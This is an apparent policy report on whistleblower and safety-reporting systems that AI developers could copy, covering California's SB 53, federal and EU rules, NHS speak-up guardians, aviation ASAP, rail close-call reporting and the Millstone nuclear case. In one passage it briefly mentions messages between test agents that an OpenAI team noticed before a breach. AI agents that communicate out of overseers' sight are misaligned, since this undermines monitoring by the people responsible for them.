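SB 53 protects each covered signer as an individual, but it does not protect gathering signatures. If a tester shows the worrying results to the recruiter to persuade them to sign as the twelfth person, SB 53 does not apply, because the recruiter has no authority to investigate or correct the problem, and the tester may have broken a confidentiality agreement. Section 7 might protect a conversation about their working conditions, but probably not sharing secret test data. The testers would do better to describe their conclusions and keep the data for the Attorney General. SB 53 would not protect any of the twelve for giving the letter to a newspaper.

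This law does very little for staff who object to military work. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened the safeguards. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) was also critical, but credited the law with giving staff a secure reporting channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights at work. Both assessments are fair, because safety testers in California have considerably better protection than before, but most of their colleagues gained little.

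### Federal proposals

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it covers dangers that are legal and fall well short of catastrophe. If a model gave hospitals wrong doses that might kill twenty patients, an employee's warning would not meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk but could easily meet the federal bill's. The bill would cover both internal and outside reports and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

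The Senate has not passed the bill. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill had six cosponsors from both parties, and 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

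In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Their version also covers contractors. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved, so the full Senate had probably not voted by then. The amendment is not known to have been adopted. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

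Congress could also weaken California's rules. A bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could suspend SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. Sayidali and colleagues discuss another draft, the Great American AI Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections, though they rate these below Grassley's.

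### European law

The European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019 requires organisations with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added breaches of the Act to that list from 2 August 2026. The directive should now protect someone who reports that a developer has not assessed the serious risks of its largest model, as the Act requires, but it may not protect someone who reports a danger that the Act permits.

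The EU directive protects groups better than SB 53 does. It covers "facilitators", who help someone make a report, and colleagues who might face retaliation because of their connection with the person reporting. It also covers contractors, job applicants and former staff. If someone suffers harm at work after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. But these rights depend on each member country's law and mainly help people who work there. The biggest American developers employ most of their researchers in the United States, and Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU.

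### When a staff committee is illegal

Employees who cannot elect members of their company's safety committee might ask their employer to set up a committee they can elect. In the United States, setting one up could be illegal. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate, interfere with or financially support a "labor organization". The Act's definition includes any committee in which employees take part and which exists, even partly, to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wrote the rule in 1935 because companies were setting up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out.

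The best-known case is *Electromation*, which the labour board decided in 1992. After employees complained about changes to their pay and attendance rules, Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts, created five committees of workers and managers to discuss absenteeism, smoking, communication, pay progression and attendance bonuses. Management set each committee's topic and size. The board ruled that the committees were labour organisations under the company's control and ordered it to disband them, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994. The board did not need to find that the company meant to keep a union out.

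A committee can "deal with" an employer without bargaining. In *Du Pont* (1993), the board explained that a regular pattern of staff making proposals and management accepting or rejecting them counts as dealing. It ruled against several committees that discussed workplace safety at a chemical plant, but allowed one-off safety conferences where employees only shared ideas. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), a case about teams with real authority over production and safety, the board took the view that a committee that can make the decision itself is also lawful, because it isn't dealing with management.

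An employer-run committee that discussed only whether a model was safe for the public, and advised another month of testing, for example, would probably fall outside the ban, since the dangers of a product are not a condition of work. It would risk falling under the ban if it also discussed the hours people work before a launch or how managers treat those who object, such as a tester demoted for saying that a model needed more testing.

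If staff connect a model's dangers to their own workload, Section 7 is more likely to protect them when they write a letter, but a committee their employer runs on the same subject is more likely to be illegal. They can avoid this problem by having a company committee review models and a union or other independent group defend the people who speak to that committee. A company could also give its committee the power to stop a release, which would suit worried employees better than an advisory role.

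The ban poses little risk to a company acting in good faith. Someone, most likely a union, has to file a charge, and the usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, with no fine. A cautious company lawyer might still cite *Electromation* as a reason to refuse an elected committee, but the argument would be weak if the committee dealt only with product safety.

### What staff gain and risk by reporting internally

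An internal channel can be much faster than a regulator. An engineer who reports the missing test on Monday could in principle hold up a release planned for Thursday, while the Attorney General's office would still be finding out whom to contact. Compliance can open the test logs the same day, and the engineer does not risk a trade secrets lawsuit by describing them to a colleague whose job is to read them. The company can also fix the problem before anyone is harmed, and nobody has to prove that it broke a law.

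The drawback is that the company writes the rules, pays the investigators, holds the evidence and decides when a concern is closed. Even a warning that reaches executives may change nothing. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, to no effect. A stronger reporting policy would have helped them only if it also sent their warning to people who were not responsible for the launch date, such as the Safety and Security Committee.

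OpenAI's policy does not commit it to publishing figures on the use of such channels, so it is unknown whether they usually work. A count of reports would not be enough to tell, because ten reports in a year could mean that the company has few problems or that few people trust the line. It would be more useful to know how many safety concerns Compliance passed to the committee and how many releases changed as a result. OpenAI could publish totals like these without revealing trade secrets, although it would have to group small numbers to avoid identifying anyone.

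The first official figures will come from California, where the Attorney General must report every year from January 2027 on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, and will not include concerns that a company settled internally or closed without acting.

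## Speak-up guardians in the English health service and the ombudsperson model

Staff who are not ready to make a formal complaint can sometimes take a worry to an ombudsperson instead. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a similar role, the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Since October 2016, every NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or community services) has had to appoint one. Guardians handled almost 210,000 cases in the nine years to March 2026.

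### How an ombudsperson works

The ombuds profession's standards are based on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality, according to the International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022). An independent ombudsperson reports to the highest possible authority in the organisation and holds no other post that could compromise the role. An impartial one does not take sides. The association used to call this neutrality, but many practitioners thought the word sounded too passive for a job that includes promoting a fair process, according to its *IOA Standards of Practice/Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020). Informality means the ombudsperson does not run formal investigations or order remedies. The only exception to confidentiality is an apparent imminent risk of serious harm.

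An ombudsperson can be useful despite having so little power. Before any formal process starts, an engineer can ask the ombudsperson which reporting channel covers a skipped safety test and what is likely to happen next. With the engineer's permission, the ombudsperson can also ask the manager about the test without accusing anyone. A manager who would fight a formal finding may respond by running the test. If the manager refuses, the ombudsperson can only take the matter higher or help the engineer make a formal report.

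An ombudsperson can also notice a pattern that nobody else can see. Suppose four testers in different teams each say that a manager cut an evaluation short. A tester who complained alone would be easy to identify. If all four agree to it, the ombudsperson can tell the chief executive that people in several teams describe the same problem, without naming the people or the teams. The ombudsperson can ask each tester what they saw first-hand, to judge how independent the reports are. Unlike an automatic escrow, a person can recognise that two differently worded complaints are about the same thing.

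The chief executive has to take the ombudsperson's word for all this, and a warning vague enough to protect four people may be too vague to act on. Ombudspersons also keep no permanent records of what people tell them, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, so a problem that surfaces once a year may be forgotten when the ombudsperson leaves.

In the United States, an employer may have to disclose its ombudsperson's confidential records in a lawsuit. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas withhold its ombudsperson's documents from a former employee who was suing it. In February 2026, according to the International Ombuds Association, the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law on ombuds practice. The model law has force only in states that adopt it.

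### Where the guardians came from and what they do

Between 2005 and 2009 many patients of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust received appalling care. A public inquiry led by the barrister Sir Robert Francis found that the trust's board had not listened to its staff and that colleagues had mistreated those who spoke up. The government then asked Francis to examine how the whole health service treated people who raised concerns. In his 2015 review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, he found that many staff kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing, and he proposed a speak-up guardian for every trust.

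Francis wanted each trust's chief executive to appoint the guardian, who would then act independently. The trust pays the guardian from its own budget. Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’* that guardians are therefore employees of the organisations they must hold to account.

Suppose a nurse has told her ward manager twice that the night shift is understaffed, and nothing has changed. A guardian can take the concern to a director, press for a timely answer and make sure the nurse hears the result. But guardians work within the trust's existing procedures and cannot order it to hire anyone.

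Guardians differ from ombudspersons mainly in their duty to support the person who speaks up and to see that managers respond, though they are supposed to be impartial about the facts. An ombudsperson owes equal consideration to the manager and the person who raised the concern. Guardians also keep case records and report anonymised totals. Most of the guardians Jones and colleagues interviewed had a second job in the trust, sometimes in human resources or senior management, and the ombuds standards would rule out many of those combinations.

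### Nine years of cases

Until 2026 a small national body, the National Guardian's Office, trained guardians and collected their figures. The table comes from its *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026), whose years run from April to March. The last column gives the share of cases that involved perceived "detriment", the health service's word for retaliation. Examples include ostracism and unfavourable shifts, according to The Independent.

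| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 4.6% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% |

Nearly nine in ten cases come from people who give the guardian their name, which suggests that most users trust the guardian to keep it private. The retaliation figure measures something different from the much higher 46% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey. It covers only what guardians recorded in a case, and someone whose manager starts excluding them six months later may never go back to report it.

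Among people who used a guardian and gave feedback, the share who said they would speak up again fell from 85.3% in 2019/20 to 75.9% in 2025/26. The share who said no barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.8%, while the share who answered "I don't know" more than doubled to 14.3%. The people who answered may not be typical, since there were only about 28% as many responses as cases in 2025/26.

Patient safety or quality of care featured in 32.0% of cases in the first year and 17.5% in 2025/26. The number of such cases almost tripled over that period, but complaints about colleagues' behaviour and staff wellbeing grew much faster.

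### More confidence or more trouble

A rise in cases could be good news, if a larger share of the people who see problems go to the guardian, or bad news, if more people see problems. If 1,000 people at a trust see a problem each year and 5% go to the guardian, there are 50 cases. The guardian's records would show the same increase to 100 cases if 10% went or if 2,000 people saw a problem and 5% still went.

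In the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the health minister Zubir Ahmed treated the record number of cases as a sign of the guardians' growing value. NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, was more cautious about a rise of almost 60% in cases among its own employees. It wrote in its *Internal Freedom to Speak Up update* that it was too simplistic to assume staff had more concerns than the year before. Jones and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what a rise or fall means. Guardians have spread to hospices, private providers and other organisations, but this explains only part of the growth in cases, because trusts account for 83% of the increase since 2021/22.

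The annual NHS Staff Survey also reaches people who never went to a guardian. About 751,000 trust employees answered in 2025, a response rate of 49%. According to the NHS (2026), 60.29% felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, compared with 62.08% in 2021. The share who would feel secure raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice fell from 75.17% to 71.10%. Cases brought to guardians rose by 85% over roughly the same period, but given these declines, growing confidence in employers is unlikely to explain the rise. Staff may have come to trust guardians more and their managers less, or they may have had more to complain about.

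Guardians can make it safer to raise concerns, but other people decide whether to act on them. In 2025, 47.59% of staff were confident that their organisation would address a concern, almost 13 percentage points fewer than felt safe raising one. In its final *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), the National Guardian's Office called this difference an "action gap" and warned that inviting concerns without responding to them leads to disillusionment.

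### Guardians' time, independence and access to boards

The main independent evaluation is by Jones and colleagues, who interviewed 87 guardians and spent three months in each of six trusts. Of the guardians interviewed, 44 had a day a week or less for the role and only 11 worked in it full time. More than half of those with a day or less still said they could do all or most of the job. They managed this by working unpaid hours, taking time from their other job or doing little beyond responding to concerns. One guardian with no allotted time avoided advertising the service for fear of creating work. A low case count can therefore mean that staff have barely heard of the guardian.

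The way guardians were appointed often weakened their independence. Of the 87 guardians, 33 got the role through a closed or informal process, often after a senior manager approached them. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian. But whenever a trust consulted its wider workforce, staff chose a full-time, openly advertised post, and the job went to an outsider.

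Access to the top of a trust also depended on the individual guardian. One senior guardian could get answers from managers who ignored more junior guardians, but thought some staff found someone so senior hard to approach. Another turned down an office on the executives' corridor because junior staff would not dare to visit it. A third had no private room and decided to resign partly because a conversation about a concern took place outside in the rain.

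Jones and colleagues recommended that trusts consider a full-time post, a budget, a private workspace, psychological support and a standard way of recording cases. Their interviews began only two years after the role did, and people who liked the scheme may have been more willing to take part. Trusts varied so much that the study could not establish which version of the role works best, and it did not measure whether patients became safer.

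The National Guardian's Office reported in *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. But in the year to March 2026, more than a third of the 184 support calls to the office came from guardians seeking help with the role itself, often because they had too little protected time or weak backing from leaders.

### The end of the National Guardian's Office

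In July 2025 a review of patient safety by Dr Penny Dash recommended that healthcare providers and NHS England take over the office's work, and the government agreed. The office closed on 30 June 2026. Guardians themselves remain, because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them, as the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025) confirmed. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements:

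| Task | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advice to guardians and basic training | NHS England |
| National case data | NHS England, from trusts and regional care boards only |
| Contact details for guardians | Each organisation; the national register has closed |
| Further training and psychological support | The guardian's employer, fully from January 2027 |
| Checks on trusts' arrangements | The Care Quality Commission, the health inspectorate |
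| Separate reviews of speaking up | None |

The national figures for 2026/27 will be harder to compare with earlier years because they will lack data from general practices and private providers. Employers are also now responsible for submitting the numbers, instead of guardians.

Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal warned that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff (summarised in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Some people NHS England consulted feared that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep its advisers suitably separate from the people who handle whistleblowers' disclosures to it. It is too early to tell whether the warning was right. The old office was not fully independent either. NHS England and the Care Quality Commission funded it, and it was legally part of the Commission, according to the consultancy James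 and West. But it could criticise the system publicly, and no other body has clearly taken on that role.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could easily copy the full-time post. NHS trusts had roughly 22 cases for every 1,000 staff in 2025/26. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 110 cases a year, or two a week, of which perhaps 20 would concern the safety of its product, though AI staff may behave differently from nurses. One person could handle that many cases, probably with a deputy. The company could also let employees help choose who fills the post, as some trusts did.

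A hospital guardian can usually understand a complaint, such as one about night shifts, without seeing confidential technical material. At an AI company, an engineer who reports that a model failed a test may have to show the ombudsperson unpublished results, and could later be accused of mishandling them. The company would need a written rule allowing any employee to share any internal material with the ombudsperson. If an outside firm did the job, its contract and the staff confidentiality agreements would need to include the same permission.

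The ombudsperson would also need enough expertise to understand the technical argument, or a technical adviser bound by the same promise of confidentiality. If the ombudsperson opens a test log the day after an engineer finds a problem in it, the access record points to the engineer. Standing access to all evaluation reports would hide which one mattered, provided the ombudsperson routinely read many of them. The company's security team would have to be barred from reading the ombudsperson's messages, even during a leak investigation, when it would most want to.

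Under the ombuds model, an ombudsperson can read a log to understand a concern but cannot rule on whether a test was adequate. A company that wants one office to do both would be building something closer to the employee concerns programmes at US nuclear plants.

A safety tester who reports a problem only to an ombudsperson might have no protection under California's SB 53, because an ombudsperson normally has no authority over the tester and no power to investigate or correct the problem. The ombudsperson should explain this at the first meeting and help the tester write to someone who qualifies under the law.

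An ombudsperson's access to directors should not depend on seniority or personal connections, as guardians' access did in some trusts. A fixed monthly meeting with the board's safety committee would work better than meetings called when a problem arises, because executives could not infer from a scheduled meeting that someone had complained. Warnings could still go without action unless the committee also had to answer each one in writing by a set date, so that the ombudsperson could tell staff what it had decided and why.

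A single company cannot copy the National Guardian's Office, but several developers could jointly fund an outside body to train ombudspersons, compare case figures and publish criticism. They would have to commit the money years in advance, because a body that depends on annual contributions has good reason to avoid embarrassing its funders.

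## Joint review of safety reports in US aviation and rail

At many US airlines, management, staff and the government jointly decide whether to punish an employee who reports a safety concern. Speak-up guardians in English hospitals can press managers for an answer but have no say in that decision. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report errors and hazards to a committee with one member from the airline, one representing employees and one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. Some railroads have a similar system for close calls, which are events that could have caused an accident but did not.

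American Airlines began testing the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with its pilots in 1994, and the FAA issued its first guidance on the program in January 1997. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, ASAP was still being tested with one group of staff at one airline when Sandia Laboratories studied how its committee made decisions. The study was published in 2000. The program's current terms are in the FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). The circular is not law, but the FAA rejects any agreement that departs from it.

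### One pilot's altitude error

Suppose an air traffic controller clears a flight to descend to 11,000 feet and the captain mistakenly sets the autopilot to 10,000. The captain notices the error at 10,400 feet and climbs back. No other aircraft is near, but she has broken a federal rule, and the FAA could suspend her licence.

The captain sends a report to her airline's ASAP manager, who logs it and passes it to the event review committee, removing her name if the members prefer. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that such a report qualifies for the programme unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. The FAA (2018) introduced an option for its member to skip meetings about some minor reports, but the member has to attend for this one because of the apparent violation.

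The committee can interview the captain and ask why the first officer didn't catch the mistake. If the first officer has not filed a report, the committee may invite him to. If he then misses the deadline, the FAA can investigate his part in the event, and the programme will not protect him. Both pilots therefore have a reason to report, and the committee is more likely to hear two accounts.

All three members have to agree on whether to accept the report and what the captain should do next. Each member must find the decision acceptable in the interest of safety, even if they don't think it is the best one. Their managers are not supposed to overrule them. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report, so neither the airline nor the union can block the captain's protection.

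If they accept it and ask her to retrain on setting and checking altitudes, the airline should keep the retraining out of her training record and personnel file. Once the committee is satisfied with her retraining, it closes the case with a reply to her, and the FAA takes no action. If she refuses to retrain, the committee excludes her report and the FAA may investigate.

The committee may also find that other crews have made the same mistake because a checklist puts the altitude check too late. It can recommend a new checklist, but the airline may adopt, change or reject it, and the ASAP manager must record the reason for any rejection. The committee therefore has much more power over what happens to the captain than over how the airline operates.

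### Which reports lose protection

The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of events outside the employee's job. It must also exclude what the circular calls the "Big Five": apparent criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude a repeat of an error it has already dealt with. If the captain had descended early on purpose to save time, she would normally have no protection. The committee can make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule in an emergency.

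Her position also depends on whether anyone else knows about the error. A report is "sole-source" if all the available evidence of the event comes from it, as hers would be if the controller had noticed nothing. The committee cannot reject a sole-source report for being late.

| Committee's decision | FAA action against the employee | Discipline by the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report; no other source | None | None, because the airline has only the report |
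| Accepts the report; other evidence exists | None | Possible, using only the other evidence |
| Excludes it as reckless, intentional or outside the job | Possible, after a separate investigation | Possible, using only other evidence |
| Excludes it under the Big Five | Possible, using the whole report | Possible, using the whole report |

A sole-source report can still get its author into trouble if the committee excludes it. The FAA's member gives investigators the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, which may be enough for them to find evidence that nobody had looked for. The second row of the table matters more to most pilots, because a controller's record of the same event can leave them protected from the regulator but not from their employer.

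### NASA's reporting system

The captain could also report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it as individuals, without a joint committee. NASA cannot punish anyone, and its analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to the public database. The analysts can warn the FAA or an airline about a hazard but cannot order them to fix it.

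If the FAA later learns of the altitude error from another source, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the captain or suspend her licence. To qualify for this protection, she must have reported the error within ten days, it must have been inadvertent, and she must have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It does not bind her employer, and nobody from her union takes part in the process.

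NASA has received more than two million safety reports and gets roughly 100,000 in a normal year. Airlines forward many of their ASAP reports to NASA, so the same altitude error can appear in both systems.

### Participation and audits

By 2009, airlines, staff groups and the FAA had signed 172 ASAP agreements. Of these, 38% covered pilots, about a quarter each covered mechanics and dispatchers, and 8% covered flight attendants. No comparable public total exists for reports. FAA offices summarise each programme's safety improvements every quarter, but the FAA keeps the combined figures on an internal site and protects them from public release.

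Federal auditors concluded in 2009 that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of the programme, because its guidance was unclear about which events qualified and it collected too little data to see trends across airlines. The auditors also worried that staff might treat the programme as an amnesty. The 2020 circular addresses some of these problems by spelling out the exclusions and requiring the quarterly summaries.

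Nobody has shown how many accidents ASAP prevents. Each committee reviews once a year whether its own corrective actions worked, which is useful but not independent. Fatal airline accidents in the United States are so rare that comparing airlines with and without the programme would reveal little. The best argument for ASAP is that it gives airlines information they would otherwise not have. For example, if no controller sees an altitude error, the crew may be the only people who know about it.

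### The suspensions around 2008

Any party can leave an ASAP at any time and for any reason. Between 2006 and 2008, the pilots' programmes at Delta, Comair, American and US Airways stopped. American's, the longest-running, lapsed in October 2008 when the airline and its pilots' union could not agree on renewal.

The unions complained that airlines had disciplined pilots over events the pilots had reported. Managers wanted to keep the right to punish serious misconduct and to act on information from other sources. The rules make this dispute possible because the two sides can disagree in good faith about whether an airline would have found the evidence without the report. Contract talks at American Airlines were also going badly, so each side could suspect the other of using the safety programme as a bargaining tool.

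The FAA pressed airlines and unions to settle, and the programmes began to return in 2009 under new agreements. The crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in February 2009, which killed 50 people, added to the pressure. Both sides also had their own reasons to return, because without ASAP pilots lost their protection from the regulator and airlines lost reports they could not get any other way.

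The union can't force the committee to accept a report, but as the dispute shows, it can withdraw from the programme if it thinks the airline is cheating. An airline that punishes a pilot unfairly therefore risks losing reports from thousands of others.

### Boeing's committees

Boeing has adapted the airline model to its factories. According to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Working With Union, FAA to Review Employee Safety Reports* (2024), it began this work in 2023 with the FAA and district 751 of the International Association of Machinists, which represents more than 30,000 of its production workers. The project therefore began before the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) describes an event review committee of the three parties that reviews certain product safety reports union members submit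 through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting channel.

SPEEA, the separate union for Boeing's engineers and technicians, has had more trouble. It proposed a committee with Boeing and the FAA on 31 January 2024 and complained that the company's counterproposal would severely restrict the committee (SPEEA, 2024). Hamilton, who covers the aircraft industry, wrote in 2025 that SPEEA and Boeing had been at odds for more than a year.

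In August 2026 Boeing offered the union SPEEA a contract that included a joint committee. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) compared the committee to an ASAP and described it as a way to raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. But the draft letter in Boeing's marked-up 2020 contract commits only the company and the union to set up the committee, by 30 June 2027, and does not mention the FAA. A joint committee of only the company and the union has nobody to break a deadlock and can't promise that the regulator will take no action.

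SPEEA's members rejected that offer. In the larger unit, which has nearly 13,000 engineers and scientists, 64.3% of voters turned it down, according to de Vries (2026) in *Boeing’s Engineers Reject a Contract and Vote to Authorize a Strike*. The contract also covered pay, health care and much else, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on the safety committee. On 1 October the union's 17,000 members ratified a later offer, according to IFPTE's *SPEEA Professional Unit and Technical Unit Members Agree to Four-Year Collective Bargaining*. It is unconfirmed whether the final contract keeps the committee.

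No results are known for the machinists' committee, but Boeing has published figures for Speak Up as a whole. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a 220% increase in reports from 2023 to 2024, and Boeing now says that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Most of the growth came in 2024, the year of the panel accident, and reports rose by at most a quarter in 2025. Boeing interprets the increase as growing trust, but as with the NHS guardians, it could also mean staff were seeing more problems. During the same period, Boeing stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the direct manager of the person who made them, which probably made the channel safer to use.

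Boeing has a more useful measure for the employees whom the FAA authorises to carry out some of its checks. An outside company surveys them every year, and the share who felt that someone had interfered with their work fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024. But a third of those surveyed in 2024 did not answer, and Boeing had changed several things at once, including who these employees report to, so the survey doesn't show that the joint committee caused the fall. Still, an AI company could easily ask its safety testers the same question every year.

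### Close calls on the railroads

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) does more than ASAP to keep the reporter's identity out of the review. For example, a train driver who runs through a switch set for another track without derailing can report it to a neutral agency outside the railroad, originally the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. The agency's staff may interview the driver before they remove identifying details and send the case to a peer review team.

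The team has members from labour, management and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail regulator. It looks for the root cause, such as poor lighting or confusing radio instructions, and recommends a correction. According to the FRA (2014), the railroad makes some corrections locally and others with help from a support team of senior managers. The programme then tracks the results and reports them to employees. The railroad agrees not to discipline people for qualifying close calls, and the FRA agrees not to penalise them. Serious accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify.

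The first pilots began in 2007 at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. The Federal Railroad Administration sponsored a five-year study of each railroad, using interviews and programme records with the names removed. To assess safety outcomes, the evaluators compared pilot sites before and after the programme began and, where records allowed, compared them with sites that had not joined.

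The Federal Railroad Administration reported that derailments had fallen at one site by the middle of its trial. It put the improvement at 31% more cars moved between incidents, which is equivalent to about 24% fewer incidents per car. It also reported fewer disciplinary cases and better relations between labour and management.

These results are encouraging, but the controls were weak. The railroads volunteered, and a company willing to share decisions with its unions may have been improving anyway. Timing could also explain much of the change. Suppose a yard that normally has 20 incidents a year joins after a bad year with 26. If the next year is ordinary, incidents fall by 23% even if the programme does nothing. Comparison with other yards corrects for this only if they had an equally bad year. The pilot programmes also overlapped with the 2008–2009 recession, when lighter traffic could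 have made yards safer in ways that adjusting for the number of cars does not fully account for.

The fall in disciplinary cases is even harder to interpret, because a programme that forbids punishment for reported close calls will reduce punishments even if nobody works more safely. The fall is good evidence that the programme protects workers, which is a real gain for them, but it does not show that there are fewer hazards.

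Later evaluations have focused on how well the system runs. *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified* (Vantuono) describes one conducted between September 2022 and June 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since published a study of a pilot at one of the largest railroads, based on documents and accounts from safety managers and review team members. The study was designed to improve the pilot, so it cannot show whether accidents fell.

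The largest freight railroads promised to join C3RS after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Talks then stalled because the companies wanted to keep the right to discipline some of the workers who reported, an issue that airlines and their unions had fought over fifteen years earlier. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern became the first of these railroads to start a new pilot, for about 1,000 workers at three locations.

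### Sharing the decision with a regulator

ASAP protects people mainly because the company can't decide alone who deserves protection. A union representative who attends every meeting learns how the committee treated earlier cases. If the committee gave one pilot retraining for an altitude error, the representative will notice when a manager wants to exclude a known critic for the same error. Outsiders could not make this kind of comparison when OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers in October 2026. The regulator can settle disagreements between the company and the union, and its promise not to act against them gives employees a strong reason to come forward.

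Some events at AI companies would suit this kind of review. The messages between test agents that an OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face breach were much like what a railroad would call a close call. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email and promptly reported it, which resembles the captain's altitude error. Under ASAP's terms, if the committee had accepted such a report, OpenAI could not have used it to discipline her. It could have used access logs for that purpose only if it had found them independently of the report.

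Joint review suits objections to company strategy much less well. A researcher who thinks a model should not be released may have no error to report, and retraining somebody would not resolve the objection. The committee could recommend a delay, but under ASAP's rules the company could decline, as an airline can reject a new checklist. A pilot who reports that the whole schedule exhausts crews faces the same difficulty.

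AI companies also have no equivalent of the FAA to include in the review. Pilots value ASAP partly because the regulator could otherwise suspend their licences, but AI researchers don't need a licence, so a promise not to suspend one would not help them. They mainly fear their employer, and ASAP's protection is weakest against employers. A developer could give an outside evaluator the third seat and the deciding vote by contract, but it could still remove the evaluator over a decision it disliked unless the contract prevented this.

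## Rebuilding trust in reporting at the Millstone nuclear plant

US airlines share decisions about discipline with their regulator by agreement, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed its requirements on the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. All three reactors were shut by the spring of 1996. The NRC then refused to let any of them restart until their owner, Northeast Utilities, had a working plan to let staff report problems without retaliation. The first reactor took 20 months to get approval to restart.

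### George Galatis and the fuel pool

Nuclear plants keep used fuel in a deep pool of water because it stays hot for years. In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast, was ordering a part for the system that cooled the pool at Unit 1. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he looked up the pool's heat load in the plant's safety report and found no calculation for the way the plant refuelled. Workers were moving the entire reactor core into the pool, which added nearly three times as much heat as the safety analysis covered.

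Galatis reported this in a memo that June. Northeast did not act on it for three months, until he filed a formal internal notice and George Betancourt, a spent-fuel specialist, backed him in writing. Over the next two years, two consulting firms and a retired NRC official whom Northeast had brought in also agreed with Galatis. Eric DeBarba, a vice president, told Time that the calculations were too cautious and that experience showed there was no problem. In 1994 the plant began moving the core in stages but left the cooling system unchanged.

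In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to suspend Unit 1's licence. NRC staff held a public meeting on 8 November and approved full-core unloading the next day (Taylor 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). The NRC later concluded that Northeast had shown "careless disregard" for the rules in earlier years but had always preserved safety margins. So Galatis was right about the licence, and DeBarba had some grounds for saying the pool was safe.

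Galatis kept his job but told Time that he thought his nuclear career was over and that he wouldn't come forward again. An NRC investigator had discussed his allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called inadvertent. Betancourt said that less than a week after he gave evidence supporting Galatis, a human resources officer told him he wasn't a team player and went through the company's termination policies. The officer called his account "slanted", according to Time.

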